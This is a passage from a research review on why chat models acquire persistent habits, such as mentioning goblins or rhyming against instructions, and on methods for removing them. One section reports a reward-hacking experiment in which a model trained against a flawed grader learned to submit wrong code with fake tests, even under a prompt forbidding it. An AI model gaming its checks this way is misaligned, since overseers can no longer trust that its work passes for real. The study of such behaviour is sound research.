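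The spread depended heavily on the training prompt. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 60.1% and 50.5%. But when the training prompt was Playful Mentor, which recalls the "playful and wise AI mentor" in OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

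On its own, that result makes OpenAI's case more puzzling, since Nerdy was the sort of distinctive setting from which the habit did not spread. A second experiment suggests an explanation. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under a more specific prompt. The gap between the training prompt and the others, averaged over three such prompts, fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The first round of training had already made goblins common under every prompt, but the second round also increased them by similar amounts across prompts.

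This fits OpenAI's loop quite well. Once recycled answers had put goblins into the model's ordinary conversation, further rewards for the Nerdy style could have made them more common everywhere. But OpenAI's account does not establish that events happened in that order.

To explain this pattern, Zhao and colleagues propose that a chat model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt, so the effects of training spread widely when it changes this character and stay local when the training prompt evokes a very different one. To measure how different two characters are, they averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the averages. The further a prompt was from the default, the more confined the habit tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

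They also moved the Playful Mentor prompt closer to the default by training the model to respond to web texts under it as it would have without any prompt. This should have made habits learned afterwards spread more widely. For sycophancy, the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance from the default explains only a little of why the goblin habit stayed mostly under the training prompt in this test.

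Zhao and colleagues found a much broader spread when they used reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for the Nerdy style, although the habit they studied was cheating at programming. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader that let the model write its own test, so an empty test earned full marks. After training under a prompt about being a programmer, the model gave a wrong solution with a fake test 49.8% of the time. Under a prompt that explicitly prohibited this, the rate rose from zero before training to 53.6% after it. Although cheating is not a matter of style, ChatGPT users also saw a rewarded habit persist against a direct instruction when they asked for poems without rhyme.

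Learned rewards can have a similar effect on style. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained models against a preference reward model and tested them on prompts not used in training. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. In clinical counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

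Habits also appeared in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, even though most reward models do not score that reasoning. The share of it that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the story prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. These tests used only the kinds of task the researchers had trained on, so they show more clearly that habits spread across subjects than that they spread across types of request.

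Learning a rewarded style can also make a model stop meeting a formal requirement that it had previously met. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learned to write small programs for its own use. For a few training steps, programs with several helper functions scored well. The model then began to write elaborate sets of helpers but gave none of the functions the required name, so the programs failed. The researchers concluded that it had learned to associate helpers with reward and applied that lesson too widely. Their evidence is the timing of the failures in one training run.

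A habit may spread less if the training prompt asks for it by name. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned from answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompt said to respond in Spanish, the model later used capitals under a neutral prompt but mostly did not use Spanish. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the result was reversed. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt requested playfulness but did not mention goblins, so by this account it would have helped keep the playfulness from spreading, but not the goblins.

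*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) did not find that distinction when it repeated the test on the same model with its own training data. Asking for Spanish suppressed both habits. Use of capitals fell from 97.2% to 2.5%, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The results differed so much between the two versions of the experiment that they are a poor basis for predicting what happened inside GPT-5.

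There is less evidence that rewarding one habit leads to different ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models consistently learned to exploit their graders, but this led to seriously harmful behaviour in only some evaluations. A habit can therefore carry over to new prompts without changing the model's general behaviour.

### From one generation to the next

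The goblins became more common over several releases, which raises the question of whether training new models on earlier models' answers is enough to make a habit grow. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased answers influence people's decisions, that those decisions end up in the text and feedback used to train later models, and that each new model is therefore more biased than the last.

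Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested part of that loop, leaving out the human decisions. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave a model a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, used its answers to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's answers to train another, and so on. A language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if a model from the fourth round or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first trained model.

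In most runs the trait stayed about the same or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In chat training, optimism grew in one case that began with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared within six rounds. Ten repeats of the 24-example case with different random choices never reproduced the growth. When a trait did grow, the answers usually became less coherent, and some became little more than strings of emojis.

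Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training. They used DPO, treating the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. The researchers say sycophancy could grow this way if a company repeatedly updated a model on feedback from users who like agreement.

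These experiments used only 12 test questions for each trait and assumed that users always prefer the newest model. Even so, they suggest that recycled answers are better at preserving a habit than at strengthening it. The recipe OpenAI described in 2025 starts from a base model, which is closer to starting again than to continuing from the last release. If the company trained the GPT-5 models this way, recycled answers could have passed the goblin habit from one model to the next, but for the habit to grow, training probably also had to keep rewarding it.

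## Which causes best explain the rhyming habit

OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward, but it has never published a cause for ChatGPT's rhyming. Outsiders can only compare the possible causes by what each one predicts. More than one may have contributed.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Raters preferred rhymed poems | Rhyme rises sharply during preference training, even where the user has forbidden it |
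| Tokenisation hides how words sound | The model rhymes badly, both before and after preference training |
| Web text links poems with rhyme | The base model already rhymes when a prompt simply calls for a poem |
| The examples used in SFT rhymed | The habit appears after SFT, before any preference training |
| Models handle negative instructions badly | The model disobeys "do not rhyme" but obeys "write free verse" |

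### Negative instructions and web text

Including the word "rhyme" in a prompt, even to say "do not rhyme", can make rhyming more likely, but this does not fully explain the habit, because ChatGPT often rhymed when the request never mentioned rhyme. GPT-4 usually rhymed when imitating Whitman, and Llama 3.1's chat model rhymed in most of the postwar poems that Heuser gave it to finish. Nor does mentioning rhyme always lead to it, since davinci-002 wrote its unrhymed lines about pizza from a prompt that included the word "non-rhyming".

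One user's trials in February 2024 also suggest that GPT-4 could process the negative wording. It rhymed when he opened a conversation by asking for a non-rhyming poem. In another conversation, he first asked whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to such a request. It answered no, then wrote an unrhymed poem. He tried each approach only once, so the difference may have been luck. Negative wording could still have added some failures. Comparing the rhyming rates for Heuser's explicit bans on rhyme and his other requests for unrhymed verse would show how many.

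Web text is a better candidate for the default style. If most of the verse online rhymes, a model trained to predict web pages will tend to rhyme after the word "poem". Heuser's base model seldom rhymed, but its prompt contained five lines of a modern poem, which indicated the kind of verse to continue. The same model might rhyme far more often if given only a title.

This association cannot explain the difference between Llama's base and chat models, since both were trained on the same web pages and given the same opening lines. It does set the starting point for optimisation, which in the odds formula multiplies the share of rhymed poems the reference model already writes. If the association on the web is strong, a weaker preference among raters could produce the same habit.

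### Words without sounds

Byte-pair encoding, the usual method of tokenisation, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words split into pieces that may not match their syllables. The token numbers don't directly show a model that "night" rhymes with "light".

Chat models are poor judges of rhyme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 100 poems in each of seven languages and asked them to list the rhyming words. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed rhymes that were correct with the share of real rhymes the model found, and has a maximum of 1. In English, the three models scored between 0.57 and 0.67 when compared with human experts' judgments. The two experts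 scored 0.88 when compared with each other, and a much simpler program that works from phonetic transcriptions scored 0.86.

The mistakes suggest that the models were matching words by spelling. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days" but grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which all end in "e". Spelling is probably not the only difficulty, though. It follows sound closely in both Italian and Czech, but GPT-4o scored about 0.8 in Italian and only about 0.6 in Czech. Some errors apparently came from applying a common rhyme scheme to a poem that did not use it. In one ballad, only alternate lines rhymed, but a model paired adjacent lines and so listed "freak" with "poem".

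Writing a particular type of rhyme on request can be harder still. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked three models for short Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme, and fewer than 4% of the poems were fully valid. The test was strict, since a poem failed if its rhymes were richer than the prompt specified. Claude 3.7's success rate rose to 73.1% when a program checked each poem, reported the errors and allowed up to 15 attempts. Some of that improvement must have come from the extra attempts.

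In the same project, the best accuracy at identifying Greek rhyme types was about 54%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so each seems to be based on 26 cases, and small differences between models mean little. But GPT-4o's accuracy rose sharply, from 7.7% to 50%, when it was prompted to reason step by step, so it evidently had some information about Greek pronunciation that it did not use when answering immediately.

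Removing tokenisation is a direct way to test its effect. In *ByGPT5*, Belouadi and Eger (2022) trained small models that read text character by character and compared them with GPT-2, which reads text in chunks. After both had trained on the same quatrains, the character-level models scored 5% to 20% higher at following a requested rhyme scheme. ChatGPT did badly on the same task in a small comparison, where it tended to put rhymes in arbitrary places even when the prompt included examples of the scheme. That comparison was less fair because the character-level models had trained specifically on labelled quatrains.

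Tokenisation makes rhyme harder, which by itself should have led to missing or faulty rhymes. ChatGPT's users instead got regular quatrains they had asked it not to write. If the model were rhyming by accident because it had no sense of sound, the rhymes would be scattered through a poem and would seldom form an AABB or ABAB pattern. Llama's base and chat models also share a vocabulary of tokens, so tokenisation alone cannot explain why one rhymed so much more than the other.

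*Creating a digital poet* describes a workshop in which researchers coached GPT-4 in Hebrew for seven months. The model managed free verse but not strict rhyme, which is further evidence that forced rhyming is not universal. The researchers suggested that a model predicting one word at a time could not plan ahead as rhyme requires.

That explanation now looks doubtful. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models chose possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end in one of them, and that changing the planned word changed the line. Predicting one word at a time therefore does not prevent a model from planning a rhyme. GPT-4 had probably seen much less rhymed verse in Hebrew than in English, which would explain the workshop's results without assuming a general inability to plan. The Claude result also makes it less likely that regular quatrains rhyme by accident,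 but it does not explain why a model would plan rhymes that the user had forbidden.

### Rhymes that are safe from bad ratings

Branwen's fullest explanation combines the effects of tokenisation and human ratings. During preference training, a poem made from rhymes the model has memorised earns a decent score almost every time, while a more adventurous poem sometimes earns a very low one. Training therefore shifts the model towards poems with memorised rhymes. Branwen thought the same process explained why ChatGPT kept telling a few old jokes even though it could explain new ones quite well.

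He described this as fear of bad ratings, but the mechanism requires only a difference in average scores. Suppose a poem with memorised rhymes always scores 1, while an unrhymed poem scores 1.2 when it succeeds and 0 when it reads like prose with line breaks. If 70% of unrhymed poems succeed, they average 0.84, so rhyming scores higher on average even though the best poems do not rhyme.

Stronger optimisation should reverse the move to safe rhymes. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of an unrhymed poem by about 5, because the model would concentrate on the unrhymed poems that succeed. The move to safe rhymes therefore happens only if the model can't produce those poems reliably, or if training stops well before the optimum.

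Tokenisation makes unfamiliar rhymes risky, so it can explain why models reuse the same few rhyme pairs, as Matthews and Hamilton found. It is unclear why it would make unrhymed poems unreliable, since free verse requires less knowledge of sound than rhyme does. Nor does it explain why a rhymed poem should score higher than an unrhymed one. To explain that, Branwen's account must still assume that raters preferred rhyme or found free verse hard to judge.

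The contractors who rated poems may even have had instructions to prefer rhyme. Branwen at first doubted that they were penalising every unrhymed poem, because raters that careless should have produced more strange habits in the chatbot. He took the idea more seriously in 2024, after the public argument over "delve" persuaded him that some of ChatGPT's odd style might come straight from the raters. OpenAI has not released the raters' instructions, which would settle the matter.

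The account makes testable predictions. The habit should be weaker in languages in which the model has memorised few rhymes. GPT-4's success with Hebrew free verse fits this prediction, but seven months of coaching could also explain it. Branwen also claimed that ChatGPT became more likely to rhyme as a poem went on, as it did in his pizza poem. But any language model tends to continue earlier patterns in a text, so one chance rhyme makes another more likely. Comparing a base model with its chat version line by line would show how much preference training adds to this tendency.

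### The dispute over mode collapse

Others looked for a cause in the training method. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept producing the same few outputs. Its response to "are bugs real?" was almost always that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When prompted for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older davinci model spread its choices fairly evenly.

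Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, did not fix this. Small increases had little effect, and larger ones turned the text into nonsense. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model often wrote a few words that fitted the change and then returned to the original ending. Janus called such endings attractors.

Janus originally attributed the behaviour to RLHF, both in the post and in its title. Janus then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. Janus corrected the post and apologised for spreading the mistake. Over several months, Janus had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them had objected.

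In a March 2023 post, another Conjecture researcher tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. Across a handful of prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the two fine-tuned models, and on one prompt they were the most concentrated of the three. The researcher concluded that they had no strong reason to think RLHF caused more mode collapse than other fine-tuning.

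Branwen objected that next-token probabilities could miss what users were noticing. A model can have many possible words at each step of a story and still reach the same ending every time. Janus had given an example from the researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI had over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and every story it began ended up describing a wedding party. At least once, the model broke off the story and started another to get there. A model could likewise have hundreds of rhyming words to choose from and still rhyme in every poem.

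In his experience, davinci and text-davinci-002 also easily wrote kinds of poem that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT would not, and the newer models kept rhyming even when explicitly told not to. He spent one evening on waka, a short Japanese form without rhyme. The older model varied its topics and forms. Text-davinci-003's poems did not rhyme, but they all read like greeting cards.

These are one person's impressions, and OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method between the two models. Still, they are some of the only evidence tying the stubborn rhyming specifically to the RLHF stage. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples also passes on raters' tastes, but probably more weakly. In the earlier example, 70% of a model's poems rhyme and raters prefer rhyme 60% of the time. If a developer keeps the poem raters prefer from each pair as a training example, about 74% of the examples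 will rhyme, compared with 99.3% of the model's poems after RLHF at β = 0.1.

### One model at several stages

Controlled comparisons avoid the uncertainty about OpenAI's methods. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first careful one. It used 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had learned to summarise Reddit posts, comparing 16 summaries of each post before and after RLHF. RLHF made the summaries much more alike in wording and meaning, but not in the logical relations between their claims. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

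Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike on those measures of wording and meaning. So the reward model's preferences alone did not cause that part of the narrowing, and the way PPO optimised for them seems to have mattered too. Raising the KL penalty reduced both variety and quality. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in an initial test on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suited short texts. They also left the base model out of the comparison, so their results cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed.

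*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of outputs from three lines of Olmo 3 models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter base. The Think line learned to reason before answering, the Instruct line learned from a broader mix of examples, and the RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

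| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the models' training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, which may have given them a uniform style. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model and recovered some of the variety that Think had lost. RL-Zero's result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce a model's variety much, but RL-Zero was not rewarded for good poems or stories.

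When the base model wrote 16 stories from the same prompt, they had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories. For the finished Think and Instruct models, the equivalent was about 2.6. Yet the Think stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's. This supports Branwen's objection, since measuring variety by wording would have shown an increase even though the stories had become more alike. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who tracked only quality would have missed the loss of variety.

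Earlier researchers had blamed DPO, reward training or SFT, depending on the task they studied, and they may also have measured different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. None of these comparisons measured rhyme. They show which stages can narrow a model's output, but not which one made it rhyme, because a model could lose most of its variety and settle on free verse.

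An experiment on cultural values is closer to the users' complaint, because it tested whether a model could still follow an instruction to depart from its default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to always favour one side, then asked some questions neutrally and others with an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side.

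The models soon defaulted to the side they had been trained on for nearly every new question. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side, including on topics that had not appeared in training. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at following those instructions. The effect also appeared when the models answered in their own words, though later than in multiple-choice answers.

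ChatGPT's rhyming when told not to is therefore not in itself a sign of RLHF. Enough rhymed examples in SFT could have made it rhyme by default and keep rhyming despite instructions. However, Dierking and colleagues' training was presumably much more one-sided than ChatGPT's, since it included no examples of following the opposite instruction.

They also found that the models had mostly stopped recognising which answer matched the instruction. Further training on recognition alone raised Llama's ability to follow both sides from near zero to over 90%, while its default largely stayed the same. ChatGPT's failure was probably partly different, because it could pick out the rhymes in its own poems. Those rhymes were mostly familiar pairs, though, and judging by later models' F1 scores, it would probably have been much less reliable at recognising rhymes in other people's verse.

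### How the causes rank

The best explanation for ChatGPT's rhyming habit is that raters preferred rhyme and optimisation exaggerated that preference. This fits the large difference between a base model and its chat version, Branwen's contrast between the two davinci models, and the odds formula's prediction that a slight preference can outweigh a rare instruction. But nobody outside OpenAI has seen any ratings of poems from ChatGPT's training, so the explanation is probable at best.

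Rhymed examples in SFT are a close second. SFT can severely narrow the range of what a model writes and can make it disobey instructions, and the contractors OpenAI asked for poems may well have written ones that rhymed. Nobody seems to have published a count of rhymed poems in any chatbot's SFT data. Rhymed examples may even be the main cause in later open models. Olmo 3's SFT examples include text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a model trained on such text can pick up their rhyming habit even if no rater preferred rhyme during its own training.

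The association between poems and rhyme on the web comes third. It probably made rhyme common before the first two causes took effect, but it cannot explain why further training made rhyme so much more common. Tokenisation ranks below it as a cause of unwanted rhyme, but it best explains why the rhymes were so repetitive. Difficulty with negative instructions comes last, because the habit also appeared when prompts contained none.

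### The missing experiment

The order of the first two causes could easily be wrong, and a fairly cheap experiment would test it. Researchers could ask each saved version of an open model, from the base model to the finished chat model, for unrhymed poems and measure how often it writes one. Olmo 3 is a good choice because its developers have released both these versions and the training data.

Each checkpoint would need four kinds of prompt:

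- a plain request for a poem
- a request that forbids rhyme
- a request for free verse that does not mention rhyme
- the opening lines of an unrhymed poem to continue

With 400 poems of each kind, the measured rates would usually be within five percentage points of the true ones. The base model would need prompts written as documents to continue, like Branwen's pizza prompt. The later checkpoints should get the same prompts to keep the comparison fair.

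If the base model often rhymed after a plain request, that would point to web text as the cause. A jump in rhyming after SFT would point to the SFT examples, and a jump after DPO would point to the preference data. If the model rhymed only when the prompt forbade it, negative wording would be the likely cause. The researchers could also search the public data and count how many poems rhyme in the SFT examples, the preferred answers and the rejected answers. Retraining without the rhymed poems would then show whether they caused the jump.

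The results would explain Olmo's habits more directly than ChatGPT's. If rhyming jumps after SFT, Olmo may have copied a habit that OpenAI's raters created, since some of the SFT examples came from OpenAI's models. A GPT model also judged some of Olmo's preference pairs. To test the role of human preferences, someone would have to ask people to choose between rhymed and unrhymed poems, including for prompts that forbid rhyme, and train the same SFT checkpoint on their choices.

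## Ways to remove a trained habit and their side effects

Developers can try to remove a habit by changing the preference data, the training objective or the SFT examples, all of which require more training, or by changing the instructions given to the finished model. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these methods on forced rhyme, so the evidence comes from other habits.

### Counterexamples for the reward model

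After finding that reward models overrated padding, jargon and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models with extra comparisons. They took pairs of answers from the models' original training data, choosing pairs in which neither answer showed the feature they wanted to discourage. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to show that feature strongly, for instance by filling it with jargon. Each new comparison paired the original winner with the rewritten loser. They mixed these with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, and fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

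On average, the reward models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs. After the repair they disagreed on 32.5%, but the result varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure (mainly lists) | +4.7 |

The repair barely changed the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so it did little damage to their general accuracy. It did worsen their scoring of lists and sycophancy, which they had not overrated to begin with. The losing answer in every new example contains the feature, so the reward model learns to score the feature lower even if the old score was not too high. A developer therefore needs to measure what people prefer before using the method.

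To remove the rhyming habit, a developer could add comparisons in which a good unrhymed poem is rated above a rhymed one, which ordinary preference data probably lacks. These comparisons would have to be limited to prompts that forbid rhyme. If the developer added them for every request for a poem, the reward model would learn to give limericks lower scores for rhyming.

The tests covered single questions in English and measured which answers the repaired reward models chose. They do not show how a chat model trained with those reward models would write.

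### Corrections for length

Some corrections for length estimate how much a reward model's score rises with length and subtract that amount. Others add a penalty for each token to the training objective or to DPO's loss. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction of the first kind on five reward models. It fits a smooth curve to score as a function of length, then subtracts the curve. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

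That figure pools answers to different prompts and does not show several side effects of the correction. During training, a chat model is rewarded for writing the answers that score best for the prompt it has been given, so the correlation within each prompt matters more. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of several solutions, accuracy was 3.6 points lower than without the correction.

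### When a correction strengthens another habit

Lamparth and colleagues also describe a more general problem they call reward bias substitution. A reward model gives credit for many surface features, which tend to occur together or to exclude one another. If a developer removes the credit for one feature, the answers that now score highest may contain more of another.

An invented example shows how this could happen with rhyme. Suppose 70% of the reference model's poems rhyme, and 20% of the rhymed poems and 60% of the unrhymed ones end with an uplifting moral. The reward model adds 0.4 points for rhyme and 0.2 for a moral. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum produces a model that rhymes in 98% of its poems and ends 65% of them with a moral. If the developer removes the rhyme bonus and trains again from the same starting point, rhyming falls to 52% but morals rise to 78%. Morals become more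 common, even though the reward for them is unchanged, because the model writes more unrhymed poems, which usually have one.

Lamparth and colleagues work out a simplified case in which the features follow bell curves and the reward is their sum. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the corrected feature and a second feature in the reference model's answers, removing the reward for the first changes the average level of the second by

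$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

Removing a habit makes a second feature more common if the two are negatively correlated. Quality can change for the same reason. If longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes answers worse.

The correlation $\rho$ depends on the reference model's answers, while the usual tests of a reward model use a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. To prove that this difference matters, the researchers constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different reference models. Any test on the fixed data gives identical results in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Yet after training, one model improves without acquiring a new habit, another improves but acquires one, a third gets worse and acquires one, and the fourth only gets worse. Measuring the chat model's own answers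 before and after the correction distinguishes these outcomes.

They also produced a substitution in real training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against a public reward model, using GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
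|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. According to the researchers, expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to omit doubt.

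The explanation is plausible for the small rise in confidence. It less clearly accounts for the much larger fall in accuracy, because the answers were a sixth shorter and may also have left out useful working. Lamparth and colleagues count a case as substitution whenever an untargeted feature shifts and true quality does not improve, regardless of how the shift happened. The experiment used only one small chat model and one reward model.

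Removing one habit does not always create another, even when a correlation suggests it could. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight chat models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that rewarding brevity could encourage flattery. But in the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

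The researchers then checked 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, counting the new tests, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that the trained model's answers had improved, but not whether other features had changed. This shows that developers rarely look for substitution, not that it usually happens. Similarly, the proof establishes that the standard tests can miss the problem, but not how often they do.

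Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying each correction on at least two different reference models, through best-of-N selection or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can detect only the habits someone chose to measure, so after correcting a rhyming habit, a developer would also want to check metre, stanza length and sentimental endings.

### Rewarding variety

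A developer can reward unusual answers instead of penalizing a particular habit. Diverse Preference Optimization, a method published in 2025, does this by changing which answers go into the preference pairs. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Each pair uses the most unusual high-scoring answer as the winner and the most typical low-scoring answer as the loser. Training then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

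If 19 of 20 poems in a pool rhyme, the unrhymed one could win, provided its quality score is high enough. However, a reward model that scores free verse too low may exclude the poem before its unusualness counts. The method also rewards departures from the norm whether or not the user wanted one. If the user asked for a sonnet, the most unusual poem in the pool might be the one that is not a sonnet, and only its quality score would stop it from winning.

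A heavier KL penalty is not a reliable substitute, since it reduced both variety and quality in the experiments of Kirk and colleagues.

### Cleaning the training data

To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured them and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. The odds formula shows why removing the reward might not have been enough. Without a bonus, the reward gap is zero, so the formula multiplies the odds of the habit by 1 and leaves them unchanged. If a model that rhymes against instructions in 86.5% of its poems is trained further with a reward that is neutral about rhyme, it will go on rhyming 86.5% of the time. To bring the rate back to 10% at β = 0.1, the developer would need to penalise rhyme by about 0.4 points. Alternatively, the developer could start again from an earlier model and clean examples.

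Filtering by word is easy, but a filter for "goblin" also removes good examples, such as fairy tales, and misses forced whimsy that uses other words. OpenAI found that "frog" was usually appropriate, so somebody has to check each word in context. A filter for unwanted rhyme would be harder to build, because it would have to compare each poem with what the user asked for.

The filter is a sensible response to the recycled examples, but its effect is unknown outside the company. OpenAI has not said how many examples it removed or how often a model trained on the filtered data mentions goblins, and GPT-5.5 started training too early to serve as a test.

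### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, requires no training. The user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, then picks one at random, weighted by probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities."

The method follows from the researchers' theory of typicality bias, in which raters add α log π_ref to an answer's real usefulness. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimum gives

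$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally useful answers, training raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1, which increases the advantage of the likelier ones. If one joke starts out twice as likely as another and the power is 5, it ends up 32 times as likely. A user who asks for one joke then keeps getting the same one. But even the most typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes, so asking for a list recovers some of the variety.

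Zhang and colleagues reported that Verbalized Sampling made creative writing, including poems, 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer directly. Much of that gain may come from asking for a list rather than for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that asked for all the answers, on questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when it gave a plain list and 87.2% when it also stated probabilities. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. The questions were simple, so the result may not hold for poems.

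Verbalized Sampling also solves a different problem from the one ChatGPT's users had, because it increases the variety among answers and they wanted a single answer that obeyed the instruction. A list of five poems gives the user more chances to find one without rhyme, but the model has to generate four extra poems, and all five could still rhyme.

### Instructions and other ways to turn a habit down

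When GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model's weights, so the fix was easy to undo. OpenAI also published a short command for users who liked the goblins. The command deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions, then starts Codex with the rest.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* measured the effect of a similar instruction on the "not X, but Y" figure. Three Claude models wrote 72 Italian texts, half of them with an added line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. With that line, the figure's frequency fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. In promotional texts it fell from 32.3 to 16.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

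The goal in the preprint is to match the human rate in each genre, about 14 for speeches and 12 for essays. The instruction brought the models' average close to that rate because the two larger models, which stopped using the figure altogether, offset the smallest, which only halved its use and probably stayed well above the human rate.

Two other methods worked without training. Generating six texts and keeping the one with the fewest instances cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and asking a model to rewrite each draft cut it to zero. Both require extra computation for every answer.

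The preprint also tried retraining, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an adapter, a small set of added weights that a developer can attach or detach. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts backfired. The model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but its use of the figure rose from 60.3 to 68.9. SFT on 797 plain texts reduced it from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human rate. The author then varied the strength of the adapter to see whether an intermediate setting would work better:

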